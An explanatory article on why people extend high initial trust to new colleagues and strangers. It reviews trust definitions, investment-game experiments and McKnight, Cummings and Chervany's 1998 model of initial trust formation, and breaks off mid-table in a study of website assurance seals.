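# High initial trust in new working relationships, and whether people extend it to new AI systems

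## Why high trust between strangers at work is a puzzle

Initial trust is the trust people place in someone they have just met, before seeing how that person behaves. It became a research problem in the 1990s, when several studies found more of it than the leading theories of trust seemed able to explain.

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a new account manager starts work at nine in the morning. By noon the new hire has a laptop, a building badge, a login to the customer database, the file on a client who brings in a tenth of the firm's revenue, and instructions to phone that client before Friday. The hiring manager has read a CV and sat through two interviews, but she has never seen the new hire calm an angry customer, keep a confidence or admit a mistake.

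Few people would call her reckless. Yet according to some well-known accounts of how trust develops, she should have given the new hire several unimportant clients before an important one. Perhaps she trusts the new hire a good deal on very little evidence, or perhaps something other than trust explains what she did. Telling these apart requires a definition of trust.

### What trust is

Researchers have defined trust in many ways. McKnight and Chervany, in *The Meanings of Trust*, reviewed sixty books and articles and found that thirty-six put trust in more than one conceptual category. These categories included a personality trait, a feeling, a belief, a behaviour and a property of institutions. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust more narrowly as the willingness of one party (the trustor) to be vulnerable to the actions of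 another (the trustee), because the trustor expects the trustee to do something that matters to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control them.

Vulnerability does most of the work here. To be vulnerable is to have something of value to lose, and the condition rules out several things that look like trust. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is perfectly predictable, and nobody trusts her with bad news on that account. Mayer and colleagues also restrict the definition to an identifiable trustee whom the trustor sees as acting with a will of its own, so a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather without trusting it. (With machines as trustees, that restriction is harder to apply.)

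Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of proposed grounds for trust to three perceived qualities of the trustee: ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a firm may trust a gifted analyst with its forecasts and still keep him away from its customers. Integrity means that the trustee holds to principles the trustor finds acceptable. Consistency alone isn't enough, because a person can be consistently selfish. Benevolence is the trustee's wish to do the trustor good apart from any profit in it, as a mentor may wish a protégé well. A trustee can have one of these qualities and lack another. For example, a kindly mentor who doesn't know how the company works can do real damage to a protégé's career.

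On the first morning, the CV and interviews give the manager some evidence of the new hire's ability, at least in the new hire's own line of work, and a former employer's reference gives her some evidence of integrity. She knows almost nothing about the new hire's benevolence towards her in particular. Mayer and colleagues accordingly expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship and benevolence to matter more as the parties dealt with each other. In their model, when the trustor has no information about the trustee, the level of trust depends on propensity, a stable tendency to trust people in general that varies from person to person. The model therefore allows for trust before acquaintance, but it doesn't specify how much there usually is.

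### Believing, being willing and acting

The manager's handover is an act, whereas trust as defined above is a state of mind. McKnight and Chervany distinguish trusting beliefs, trusting intentions and trusting acts. A trusting belief is the belief that the other person is able and willing to act in one's interest. A trusting intention is a willingness to depend on that person in a given situation, and to feel relatively secure doing so, even though it could turn out badly. A trusting act is actually depending on them. McKnight and Chervany collected more than a dozen examples of such acts from earlier research, including placing money or authority in someone's hands, sharing information openly, making an informal agreement and loosening the rules that someone works under. A trusting belief normally leads to a trusting intention, which normally leads to a trusting act.

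An act of trust is often poor evidence of what the trustor believes about the trustee. Mayer and colleagues proposed that a trustor compares her trust with the risk she perceives in the situation, apart from her view of the trustee, and acts only if her trust is greater. On this account, two managers who trust a new hire equally may act differently if one has a forgiving client and the other has a client who is threatening to leave. A handover implies that the manager's trust exceeded the risk she perceived, but not by how much. If that risk was trivial, the handover is very weak evidence of trust.

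Controls also make it harder to infer trust from behaviour. A supervisor who watches an employee by video camera relies on the camera for good behaviour, so McKnight and Chervany do not count this as trust in the employee. If the manager in the first-day story can see every call the new hire makes and can cancel the database login in a minute, some of her calm comes from those controls, and nobody could tell how much by watching her.

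People can act on trust before they believe the other person is trustworthy. Mayer and colleagues noted that an employee who wants to learn whether a new manager is benevolent may first have to make himself vulnerable and see what the manager does. They compared this to blind faith. On that reading, handing a new colleague the important account is partly a test of that colleague.

### Why trust ought to start low

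In 1967 the psychologist Julian Rotter published a widely used questionnaire on general trust. In one item, respondents judge whether it is better to be cautious with strangers until they have given evidence that they are trustworthy. Such caution is familiar advice, but several theories also use a similar idea to describe how trust actually grows. Any theory in which trust starts low and rises with good experience can be called an incremental-trust model.

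The sociologist Peter Blau (1964), in *Exchange and Power in Social Life*, explained the low start by the nature of favours. A buyer and a seller agree in advance what each will hand over. But someone who does a colleague a favour expects some return and can't specify it, bargain over it or enforce it, and so has to trust the colleague to make it. People therefore begin with small favours, which carry little risk and require little trust. A worker who helps a colleague a few times and gets nothing back stops, having lost little, but if the colleague reciprocates, the colleague has shown that larger favours are safe. In this account the transactions start small, so Blau's claim bears directly on what people do for new colleagues and only indirectly on what they think of them.

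Calculative accounts, associated with the sociologist James Coleman and the economist Oliver Williamson, derive low initial trust from weighing gains against losses. Let p be the probability that the trustee behaves well, G the trustor's gain if so and L her loss if not. Trusting is worthwhile when pG > (1 − p)L, which is the same as p > L/(G + L). If good handling of the client is worth 1 to the manager and losing the client would be a loss of 4, she should hand over the account only when she is more than 80 per cent sure of the new hire. That confidence would have to come from the trustee's incentives, such as a penalty for cheating or a relationship worth keeping. McKnight, Cummings and Chervany (1998), in *Initial trust formation in new organizational relationships*, concluded that these theories predict little trust where such incentives are missing. That prediction also requires the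 assumption that p is low for a stranger without incentives or a record, because the inequality doesn't determine p. A first day at work is also a poor place to test the prediction, because a new employee has a salary, a career and a reference to protect.

In the mid-1990s, Lewicki and Bunker described trust at work as a sequence of three stages, each with its own basis. In the first, calculus-based trust, each party weighs the benefits of keeping the relationship going against what it could gain by cheating or leaving. Repeated and varied dealings may turn this into knowledge-based trust, where each party knows the other well enough to predict what it will do. A few relationships go on to identification-based trust, in which the parties have taken on each other's wants and values so fully that one can act for the other. Many relationships never leave the first stage and don't need to. A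 dry cleaner's customer, for example, wants only clean shirts at a fair price. According to *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006), trust in this model begins at zero, or a little above it if the first impression is favourable. In an earlier version by Shapiro, Sheppard and Cheraskin, trust seems to start below zero, with each side mainly trying to protect itself.

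In the stage model, the manager by definition can't have knowledge-based trust in the new hire on the first day, because she has never observed the person's conduct. If she trusts the new hire strongly anyway, then either calculation supports far more trust than the model allows, or her trust has a basis that the three stages leave out.

### The paradox

Several theorists hold that trust develops gradually, and McKnight and colleagues argued that these theorists implicitly assume it starts small. They contrasted this view with findings of high initial trust, which surprised researchers who had expected the same. In a 1995 experiment, strangers often sent each other money with no assurance of getting any back. Roderick Kramer, in a survey published in 1994, found high trust among MBA students who had not previously known one another. McKnight and colleagues use "initial" to mean the point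 at which the parties first meet or interact. A colleague of six weeks may still be new to the office, but trust in that colleague is no longer initial in this sense, since six weeks is plenty of time to see how someone works.

"Paradox" is a strong word for this, because the claim that trust grows with good experience is compatible with the claim that strangers already trust each other a good deal. The two conflict only if trust starts near the bottom, a premise that McKnight and colleagues present as one the theorists left implicit. Blau came close to stating it for the size of favours, and the early experimenters on cooperation games, as Lewicki and colleagues describe them, presumed that players with no shared history began with zero trust in each other. Lewicki and Bunker were less strict about it, so a stage theorist has ways to reply. But a theory that explains trust by the trustee's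 observed conduct still needs to explain trust that exists before there is any conduct to observe, whatever level that trust starts at.

Lewicki and colleagues found three starting points in the literature that treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. Most theories of how trust develops assume that it starts at zero. Others assume moderate or high initial trust, and Lewicki and colleagues place the 1998 paper in this group. It attributes initial trust to the trustor's personality, institutional safeguards and quick judgments about the other person. The third starting point is distrust, which can arise, for example, from a bad reputation or from workplace monitoring that employees take as a sign of suspicion. High initial trust therefore depends on certain conditions and should not be expected between all strangers.

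People may act as if they trust a stranger even when their trust starts at zero. Jones and George, whom Lewicki and colleagues treat as typical of the zero-baseline view, argue that most people at a first encounter suspend the belief that the other person might be untrustworthy and act as if they shared that person's values, because the alternatives are open distrust or a laborious investigation. An observer might well report this behavior as high initial trust, although in this theory trust starts at zero.

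In *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust* (2009), a paper on remote teams, Robert, Dennis and Hung argued instead that the trust people have before interacting and the trust they build by interacting are two forms with different origins. If so, high trust measured on the first day and a slow rise measured over the following year may not be measures of the same thing.

### Four questions, and the word "high"

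Much of the difficulty comes from running separate matters together. Before drawing a conclusion from any report of high initial trust, one should ask:

1. How high was the trust, and against what yardstick?
2. What did it rest on? The trustee's own record is only one candidate. Others include the trustor's general disposition, the trustee's role or group, the rules of the setting and the trustee's incentives.
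3. Was it justified? Unearned trust, meaning trust that doesn't rest on this trustee's own record, can be perfectly sound if other evidence supports it, such as a careful hiring process.
4. How much was at stake? What the trustor actually handed over, and what she could lose by it, may be far less than her stated trust would suggest, or far more.

"High" trust can mean several things. It can mean trust above zero, which is clear enough when a person either hands over money or keeps it, but much less clear on a questionnaire. Suppose the manager's answers about the new hire average 3 on a scale from 1 to 7. If the bottom of the scale stands for distrust, a 3 means she is mildly suspicious. But Lewicki and colleagues report that some researchers measure trust and distrust on separate scales. The bottom of the trust scale then stands only for an absence of trust, so the same 3 means she trusts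 the new hire somewhat. "High" can also mean above the midpoint, which depends partly on how the questions are worded. Or it can mean higher than a theory predicted, and if the theory predicted zero, almost any trust counts as high.

High trust can also mean trust that is higher than the evidence warrants. This sense matters to someone deciding whether to trust less, and establishing it requires knowing how trustees behave as well as how much the trustor trusts them. Suppose the manager is 85 per cent sure that the new hire will handle the client well. That is above the 80 per cent she needed, well above the middle of the range, and far more than a theory with a zero baseline would predict. But if nine in ten people hired by the same process handle their first client well, she trusts this one slightly too little.

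## Money sent to anonymous strangers in the investment game

The best-known evidence that people trust strangers comes from the investment game, also called the trust game. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, designed it to remove the usual reasons for relying on a stranger: a reputation to protect, a contract, the threat of punishment. Most people still sent the stranger money, and McKnight and colleagues later cited the result as a case of high initial trust. But the game measures only what people do, and much of the research since 1995 has tried to work out which beliefs or motives lead them to send money.

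### How the game works

Two players sit in different rooms with $10 each. The sender decides how much of her $10 to pass to the receiver, from nothing to all of it. The experimenters triple whatever she passes, and the receiver decides how much of the tripled money to send back. The players play only once and never learn who the other was. Even the experimenters can't match a decision to a person, so players don't have to worry about looking selfish to them.

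The standard argument for sending nothing starts with the receiver, who moves last. If he cares only about his own money, he keeps everything, because nobody can reward or punish him for what he returns. A sender who also cares only about her own money, and who knows he will do this, sends nothing. Each goes home with $10, although they would have had $40 between them if she had sent all her money.

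This argument assumes that both players are selfish and that the sender knows the receiver is. A selfish sender who suspects that many receivers have a conscience may send a lot. So money sent in this game is evidence that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but it doesn't by itself show that senders are kind.

If a selfish sender gives x dollars and the receiver returns a fraction r of the tripled sum, she ends with 10 + (3r − 1)x, so she profits only if r is more than one third. Suppose she thinks some receivers split the tripled money evenly and the rest keep it all. She gains x/2 from the first kind and loses x to the second. Under the calculative rule p > L/(G + L), she should send money only if she thinks more than two in three strangers will share.

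### What senders did and what they got back

Of the 32 senders, 30 sent money. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, five sent all $10, six sent $5, and the average over all 32 was $5.16. Among the 28 receivers whose partner had sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing, while another 12, by EconPort's count, returned more than their partner had sent.

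Receivers returned an average of $4.66 (Cox, 2004, *How to identify trust and reciprocity*). The average sender therefore lost 50 cents and went home with $9.50, and the average receiver with about $20.80. Receivers gave back 30 per cent of the tripled money, just short of the third that senders needed to break even.

The loss came from senders who chose amounts other than $5 or $10. People who sent $5 got back $7.17 on average, and people who sent $10 got back $10.20. The 19 who sent other amounts put in $85 in total and got back about $55, a loss of roughly $1.60 each. Perhaps receivers saw $5 and $10 as clearer gestures than $3 or $7, but only five or six people sent each of the two round amounts, which is too few to conclude much.

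Berg and colleagues then ran the game again in a "social history" treatment, in which new players' instructions included a summary of what the first 32 pairs had done. The summary described how receivers in general had behaved but not how the sender's own partner had, so any trust she placed in that partner was still unearned. Berg and colleagues thought the summary could either raise or lower the amounts sent, because senders might notice that sending $5 or $10 had paid off, or they might dwell on the receivers who had kept everything.

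| | No history | Social history |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 32 | 28 |
| Senders who sent something | 30 | 25 |
| Average sent | $5.16 | $5.36 |
| Average returned | $4.66 | $6.46 |
| Average sender's gain or loss | −$0.50 | +$1.10 |

Sending rose by only 20 cents, which is well within chance. Nearly all of the improvement came from receivers, and even that difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weak standard. The second group of senders had just read a report in which the average sender lost money, yet they sent about as much as the first group. If the first group had sent money only because they overestimated strangers, the second group should have sent less.

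The summary seems to have affected which amounts people chose more than how much they sent overall, since half the senders now chose exactly $5 or $10. Jiang, Lunawat and Shapiro (2015), in *The Impact of Financial Histories on Individuals and Societies*, measured this bunching with entropy, a quantity from information theory that is larger when choices are more spread out. In the 1995 data, the entropy of the amounts sent fell from 3.14 to 2.88 when players saw a history. They then ran five sessions of their own, giving each group after the first a report on the previous group. Choices again tended to converge, but the pattern was weaker and more mixed than in 1995.

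Ortmann, Fitzgerald and Boeing (2000), in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History*, tested whether senders invest because they haven't thought about what a selfish receiver would do. They changed how they presented the information and gave participants a questionnaire that prompted them to reason strategically. To their surprise, none of these treatments reduced the amount people invested. They could not reproduce the reduction that some earlier experimenters had reported.

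*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) collected 162 replications of the game, with more than 23,000 participants. The 1995 averages were ordinary. In a 2003 survey of such experiments, Colin Camerer put typical sending at about half the stake and typical returns at about a third of the tripled sum. But averages vary considerably between studies. In *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier version of Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis that covered 84 replications in 29 countries, the average amount sent ranged from 31 to 76 per cent of the stake, and differences in procedure accounted for about 40 per cent of the variance. The 2011 analysis linked the amount sent to details such as whether the experimenters paid everyone or only a random few, and whether the partner was a real person or a simulation. So people reliably send money to strangers, but the game doesn't provide a figure for trust in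 strangers that would also apply in an office.

### Trust or generosity

Someone might send money to a stranger without expecting any back, because she likes that the stranger gets three dollars for each one she gives up. Cox pointed out that the original design doesn't separate this sender from one who expects a return. He proposed a stricter test, under which sending counts as trust only if the sender gives more than she would if she knew nothing would come back.

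Cox assigned students at the University of Arizona to three treatments. In the first, pairs played the ordinary investment game. In the second, receivers had no decision to make and kept the tripled money, so anything a sender gave was a gift. In the third, receivers got the same sums as receivers in the ordinary game, but no sender had chosen to give them the money. The difference in sending between the first two treatments measures trust. The difference in returns between the first and third measures reciprocity, meaning the wish to repay a kindness.

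Senders gave less when they could get nothing back, so some of the money in the ordinary game reflected trust. But they still gave away 36 per cent of their stake. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2017), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, repeated the three treatments with American online workers and a stake of $1. Senders passed 62 cents on average in the ordinary game and 36 cents in the gift version. By simple subtraction, trust accounts for 26 cents, or about two fifths of the amount sent. About half the workers who started the experiment didn't finish it, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

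Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, ran the same comparison with US participants recruited through Prolific, an online platform. They too found that senders gave less when receivers could return nothing. Neither they nor Mayo and colleagues could reproduce Cox's result for receivers. In both studies, receivers returned about as much when the money had come to them automatically as when a sender had chosen to send it. The averages in the study by Mayo and colleagues were 63 and 54 cents, a gap that could easily be due to chance in so small a sample. If the true gap is close to zero, strangers who return money in this game do so mostly out of decency rather than because someone trusted them.

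In a harsher version of the game, Cox and Cary Deck had senders choose only whether to engage with a partner or leave. According to EconPort's summary, 17 of 30 senders engaged, compared with 2 of 30 in a control version that allowed only plain giving. Generosity can't explain much of that difference, so most of the 17 were presumably counting on their partners to share the money. This is about as clear a case of trust as the game has produced, but 13 of the 17 partners kept everything.

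### What senders expected

Comparing treatments shows senders' beliefs only indirectly. Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006) asked senders directly in *Decomposing trust and trustworthiness*, a study of 359 students in Russia, South Africa and the United States. Each sender played both the ordinary game and a version in which the money sent was a gift and was tripled, and said how much she expected to get back in the ordinary game. The stake was 100 units, worth $100 in Boston, but the experimenters paid out for only one randomly chosen pair in each game.

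Senders passed 45 units on average, and receivers returned 27 per cent of what they received. In the gift version, people gave 24 units. Subtracting the gifts leaves a little under half of the amount sent as dependent on the chance of a return, close to the online study's result. Ashraf and colleagues distrusted this subtraction, though, because 24 of their senders passed less in the ordinary game than in the gift version, and for them it would give a negative amount of trust.

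Most senders did not expect to profit. Of the 159 who sent anything, 36 per cent expected to get back more than they sent, 26 per cent expected to break even and 38 per cent expected a loss. On average they expected receivers to return about 30 per cent of the tripled money, which was close to what receivers actually returned. But people who sent everything expected about 150 units back and got about 100.

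The 38 per cent may have been trusting the receivers as well as giving. A sender who would happily give away 20 units might send 50, expecting 40 back. She expects to lose 10, but she still trusts the receiver by Cox's test, because she is relying on him for the other 40 and will be much poorer than she intended if he keeps it.

Ashraf and colleagues also asked why some people send more than others. Background facts such as age, country and attitude to risk explained 15 per cent of the variation in sending. Adding how much the sender expected back raised the figure to 58 per cent, adding her gift instead raised it to 31 per cent, and adding both raised it to 62 per cent. People who expected more back sent more, and generous people also sent somewhat more. Willingness to gamble made no clear difference.

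This does not prove that belief drives sending. The senders stated their expectations alongside their decisions and earned nothing for accuracy, so some may have chosen an amount first and then stated an expectation that justified it. The percentages also describe only differences between people. A shared motive that led everyone to send an extra 20 units would raise the average but explain none of the variation.

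Ashraf and colleagues thought they had found such a motive, enjoyment of the act of trusting, because their statistical model predicted that even a person who expected nothing back and gave nothing away would send some money. This is weak evidence, because the prediction is for someone who scores zero on both age group and economic situation, and both scales start at one. The effect of the order of the games is perhaps more telling. Senders who had already played the gift versions passed 37 units in the ordinary game, while those who played the ordinary game first passed 52. Few people can have changed their opinion of strangers that much in a few minutes, and the senders' stated expectations barely changed.

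People's stated trust in strangers is also a poor guide to how much they send. Students who said they could trust strangers not to cheat them sent no more than other students. Edward Glaeser and colleagues had earlier found the same at Harvard, but Ernst Fehr and colleagues found a link between answers to similar survey questions and the amount sent. This disagreement matters for any theory that explains initial trust by a general disposition to trust.

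### Trust as a show of respect

In experiments by the psychologists David Dunning and Detlef Fetchenhauer, people underestimated how many strangers would return money, yet many handed money over at odds they would have refused in an ordinary gamble. Dunning and Fetchenhauer attribute this to a social norm of treating a stranger as a person of good character, which people feel they ought to follow whatever they privately suspect. In their account, keeping the money can feel uncomfortable because it would imply that the stranger is dishonest.

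If they are right, Cox's comparison measures more than expected return. In the gift version the receiver has no chance to be honest or dishonest, so a sender who keeps the money implies nothing about the receiver's character, as they would in the ordinary game. Some of the extra money sent in the ordinary game could therefore come from respect, and the subtraction would count it as trust based on belief. As a motive people share, the norm would also raise everyone's sending without showing up in the differences between them.

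The account has to explain why people would follow a norm in an anonymous game, where a receiver can't complain to the person who snubbed him. People can still follow a norm in private if they have internalized it, and Berg and colleagues designed the social history treatment with internalized norms in mind. The evidence on beliefs is less consistent. Dunning and Fetchenhauer found that people were too cynical about strangers, whereas the senders Ashraf and colleagues questioned were about right on average, and those who sent everything were too optimistic. Both groups of researchers found people sending money that they would have kept if they had only been trying to make a profit.

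### From the laboratory to the first day at work

People in the investment game often act trustingly even though their expectations of strangers are fairly modest. Nearly everyone sends something, and the usual amount is far above the zero that would be sent if everyone were selfish. But the typical sender in the study by Ashraf and colleagues expected to get back slightly less than she needed to break even. She expected more than selfish strangers would return, and generosity and perhaps a sense of obligation account for the rest of what she sent. If trust requires a positive expectation, only part of the money sent counts as trust.

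This is still hard to reconcile with a theory in which trust starts at zero. Senders had no record of the stranger's behavior, no contract and no future dealings to protect, yet they expected him to return nearly a third of his windfall. Some of that expectation may have come from knowing that he was a student at the same university, which is evidence about a group rather than about his own conduct.

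Employment differs from the game in ways that could make trust either more or less likely. A manager can rely on the new hire's incentives and on her own controls, and the senders had neither. But a manager may lose a client and be blamed for it, while a sender can lose at most $10 that she was given a few minutes earlier. The norm of respect, if it exists, should have a stronger effect in an office, where the new colleague is present and will notice if the manager withholds an important file.

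Strangers may also behave better outside the laboratory than in it. In *Honesty in the City*, Dufwenberg, Feldman and colleagues (2022) studied taxi drivers in Mexico City, in a setting that let them control for repeat business and reputation. The drivers were very trustworthy, even after passengers had haggled over the price. If new colleagues are like those drivers, it is not a mistake for a manager to trust them readily.

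The game differs most from a job in what the trustee has to do. Any receiver can return money, so the sender needs to judge only whether he will, which depends on his integrity and goodwill. A manager has to judge those too, but she also has to judge whether the new hire can calm an angry client, and she can't learn that from how many people send $5 to a stranger.

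## The 1998 model of how initial trust forms

McKnight, Cummings and Chervany built their 1998 model to explain two findings of high initial trust. In the first, strangers sent each other money in the investment game. The second, from a survey of business students, is closer to working life because the students were judging people they had to work with.

### The survey of MBA students

In *The Sinister Attribution Error*, Kramer (1994) surveyed 204 students on a two-year MBA programme, half of them starting their first year and half their second. In a questionnaire on the school's culture, the students reported how much they trusted other MBA students. Trust averaged 5.25, apparently on the seven-point scale that Kramer used elsewhere in the paper. Suspicion averaged 3.62.

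Kramer was studying distrust and mentioned the level of trust only in a footnote, where he called it "fairly high". McKnight, Cummings and Chervany described the students as strangers to one another, and Huang and Guo later repeated that description in *Trust Factors in a Manager-Employee Relationship over Time*. It fits at most half the sample, because the second-years had already spent a year at the school together. The figure of 5.25 pools both years. If first-years averaged 4.5 and second-years 6, the pooled figure would still be 5.25, and trust would have grown with acquaintance, as the incremental theories predict. Kramer did not break trust down by year, so his survey can't rule this out.

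He did compare how the two years reacted to slights. Each student read eight short stories in which another MBA student seemed to let them down, and rated how likely the offence was to be intentional and aimed at them. First-years gave an average rating of 3.92 out of 7 when the offender was a second-year and 3.33 when the offender was another first-year. Second-years averaged about 3.4 in both cases. So the newcomers were more suspicious of established members of the school than of each other. Most new employees are surrounded by long-serving colleagues, so they may bring some suspicion as well as trust.

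Kramer thought the high average was consistent with people's well-documented preference for members of their own group. The 1998 model includes a version of that explanation as one of several inputs.

### The trustor's disposition

The model ends in a trusting intention, which follows from four trusting beliefs: that the other person is benevolent, competent, honest and predictable. How much each belief matters depends on the situation. McKnight and Chervany give the example of a patient who needs her doctor to be competent and doesn't mind whether the doctor works out of kindness or for money. She has reason to care about the doctor's motive when there are two possible treatments and the doctor earns more from one.

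At a first meeting, people cannot base any of these beliefs on watching how the other person behaves over time. The beliefs rest partly on disposition to trust, which has two components. McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar restated these components in *Trust in E-Commerce Vendors* (2000), a plan for an experiment based largely on the 1998 model. Faith in humanity is the assumption that other people are usually upright, well-meaning and dependable. Trusting stance is the assumption that treating people as though they were well-meaning and reliable brings better results.

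Suppose two shop managers each give a temporary worker the keys to the stockroom. One thinks hardly anybody steals. The other thinks plenty of people would, but she has noticed that temps work badly when she treats them as suspects, so she gives the keys to all of them. The first manager's trusting belief comes from faith in humanity. The second manager has a trusting intention without much trusting belief, because her trusting stance is a policy that doesn't depend on what she thinks of this worker.

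Disposition ought to matter most when the trustor has little other information. Huang and Guo describe a 2005 experiment by Gill and colleagues that supports this. Participants' general disposition was related to how much they trusted a person when information about that person's trustworthiness was ambiguous, but not when it was clear. But *Subjective Norms, Dispositional Trust, and Initial Trust Development* reports that disposition had no influence on the initial level of trust. Subjective norms, which are a person's sense of what other people expect them to do, did influence it, but their effect disappeared once participants could judge the other party's behaviour.

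Even where disposition predicts trust, it explains why some people trust more than others better than it explains why average trust is high. Saying that people trust new colleagues because they tend to trust people doesn't explain why that tendency is usually strong enough to produce high trust. The rest of the model has to explain all or much of this.

### The setting

Institution-based trust also has two components. Structural assurance is the belief that contracts, guarantees, laws and similar protections make a situation safe. A ward nurse who hands her patients over to an agency nurse she has never met can rely on a professional register, a regulator and the agency's checks. Situational normality is the perception that things look the way they should. If a new accountant asks a colleague for last year's ledger from her desk on Monday morning, he will probably fetch it, but he probably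 won't if she asks in the car park on Sunday night.

In the model, the setting can affect trust in two ways. It can shape trusting beliefs about the other person. For example, a manager may believe that a new hire will be honest because the firm dismisses people who aren't. The setting can also affect trusting intention directly, as when the manager is willing to go ahead because insurance would cover any loss, whatever the new hire is like. Disposition affects trust partly through a person's view of the setting, since people who think well of others also tend to think well of institutions.

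The direct route doesn't fit well with the definition of trust as willingness to be vulnerable. If the insurance covers everything, the manager has nothing to lose and so isn't trusting the new hire. Structural assurance can support trust only if it leaves some of the risk.

### Quick judgments about the person

The trustor can also learn something by placing the new person in a category. The model has three forms of categorization.

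In unit grouping, the trustor puts the newcomer in the same group as herself. An engineer may trust an engineer from her own firm more readily than a contractor, even before either has done any work for her. Huang and Guo cite an experiment by Tanis and Postmes in which first-year university students, given no clues to anyone's personal identity, behaved more trustingly towards members of their own group.

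Reputation means attributing qualities to a person based on second-hand information, as when a former employer says that a candidate never misses a deadline. It is the most specific of the three, but the people who pass on the information may slant it. In a study of managers at a high-tech firm, Burt and Knez found that gossips tended to pass on stories that fitted the relationship they thought the listener already had with the person being discussed. Bad stories also affected trust more than good ones.

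Stereotyping means placing the newcomer in a broad category, such as a profession, an age group or a sex. For example, a finance director who expects auditors to be careful may assume that a new auditor is careful too.

Similarity and stereotypes can affect trust in opposite ways. A 1983 study of an American state agency found that employees trusted managers of their own sex more, but a study ten years later found the opposite. Lau and colleagues found that employees in Chinese retail firms considered managers with more education or a higher rank than their own more trustworthy than managers who resembled them. The model doesn't specify which process has the stronger effect, so someone who knows only that a new manager is unlike her staff can't predict whether categorization will raise or lower their trust.

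### Small tests and the illusion of control

The last input affects beliefs the trustor has already begun to form. A manager with a favourable but tentative impression of a newcomer checks it in some small way. She makes a joke and the newcomer laughs, or she asks an easy question and gets a sensible answer. She now feels that she has tested the newcomer and is in control of the situation. McKnight, Cummings and Chervany called this an illusion of control, because the feeling is stronger than the test justifies.

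Suppose the manager is 80 per cent sure that a newcomer is reliable, and that 98 per cent of reliable people and 95 per cent of unreliable people would pass her test. A pass should multiply her odds of 4 to 1 by 0.98/0.95, giving about 4.13 to 1, so her confidence should rise to 80.5 per cent. If she comes away 95 per cent sure, nearly all of the increase is illusory.

### One new hire in the model

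Before the new account manager in the first-day example arrives, the manager already assumes that most people are honest. She also knows that her firm checks references and puts a confidentiality clause in every contract. This gives her some belief in the new hire's honesty. The new hire arrives on time at nine o'clock, collects a badge and asks where to sit, as new hires normally do, and nothing puts the manager on her guard.

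She knows that the new hire comes from a competitor whose account managers are generally good (a stereotype), that a former boss praised the new hire's calm with difficult customers (reputation), and that she and the new hire went through the same graduate training scheme (unit grouping). She therefore believes that the new hire is competent and probably predictable. She has the least reason to believe that the new hire is benevolent, since she has little more to go on than the shared training scheme and her general view of people.

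At ten she asks for a summary of the client's file and gets a clear one. Many less capable people could have written it, but she feels it confirms her impression. She also usually gives new staff real work early, because she thinks they rise to it. By eleven she is willing to let the new hire phone the client. Whether she does so also depends on the risk, as in the theory of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman.

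The model explains high initial trust only where most of the inputs are favourable. A cynical manager at a firm that never checks references would follow the same steps and end up with low trust in a new hire from a company with a bad reputation. The inputs will often be favourable at work, because employers screen applicants, write contracts and give people job titles, but that claim is separate from the model and needs its own evidence.

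### When initial trust breaks and when it lasts

Trust formed in this way consists largely of assumptions, which McKnight, Cummings and Chervany regarded as tentative. What the trustor learns first-hand seems more reliable to her than a reputation or a stereotype, so it readily replaces them, sometimes quickly. By the same reasoning, trust with only one basis should be more fragile than trust with several. If the manager relied only on the former boss's praise, one clumsy phone call could end her trust, but the call would remove only one of several reasons if she also had faith in people, in the firm's checks and in the training scheme. High stakes should make trust more fragile too, because someone with a lot to lose watches closely for signs of trouble.

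Other processes protect a first impression. People tend to keep the opinions they form early in a relationship and to interpret later events in light of them. Much of what happens between colleagues is open to interpretation. If the new hire walks past in the corridor without saying hello, a manager who already trusts the new hire will assume it was preoccupation. Initial trust should therefore survive a good deal of ambiguous evidence but collapse after something with only one plausible explanation, such as a forged expense claim. Early dealings that go well also help, because they let the trustor replace assumptions with facts.

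Kramer's second experiment shows that ambiguous evidence can just as easily work against trust. He sat 56 MBA students in front of joysticks in a dark room and told them that they and five other players controlled a dot of light on a screen. Everyone would earn one cent a second while the dot stayed in the centre. If it moved into one player's segment, that player would earn 1.5 cents and the others half a cent each. The joysticks did nothing and the dot never moved, but a still light in a dark room appears to drift.

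Halfway through, Kramer asked half the students to write down what they thought the other players' motives were, and the rest to describe their experience with computers. He also pointed a running video camera at some of the groups. Students who were neither on camera nor asked about motives rated their group's trustworthiness at 4.57 out of 7. Ratings in the other three conditions averaged between 2.71 and 3.00, although nobody had cheated in any of them. Students who had written about motives were also more confident in their judgments, 5.10 against 4.46, although they had no more information than anyone else.

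Their confidence in a bad impression grew much as a manager's confidence in a good one does after an easy test. Kramer suggested, but did not test, that people might also make the opposite mistake of reading too much goodwill into others, which he called a benign attribution error.

### A test of institutional cues on the web

Business websites were a convenient place to test parts of the model, because a first-time visitor has no experience of the company behind the site. Many companies displayed seals from outside organizations, hoping to gain visitors' trust. In *Shifting Factors and the Ineffectiveness of Third Party Assurance Seals*, McKnight, Kacmar and Choudhury (2004) tested whether the seals worked.

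They recruited 343 students at three American universities and first measured their disposition to trust and their belief that legal and technical protections made the web safe. Each student then imagined that their landlord wouldn't fix the broken air conditioner in their apartment, and that a friend had seen an advertisement for a legal advice site. The researchers told a random half of the students that one of the country's top 50 law firms ran the site. They also told some students that the site carried a seal from TRUSTe, which vouches for privacy policies, and others that it carried one from the Association of Trial Lawyers of America. They mentioned no seal to the rest.

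The students first rated their trust in the business from the description alone. They then visited the site, which the researchers had built, looked up their rights and rated their trust again. Students who had heard about a seal now saw it on every screen, larger than the menu buttons.

The table gives the results for trusting beliefs. A coefficient of 0.25 means that a student who scored one standard deviation higher on a factor trusted the business about a quarter of a standard deviation more, with the other factors held constant.

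| | Before the visit | After the visit | After, with site quality added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to trust | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Belief that the web is safe | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
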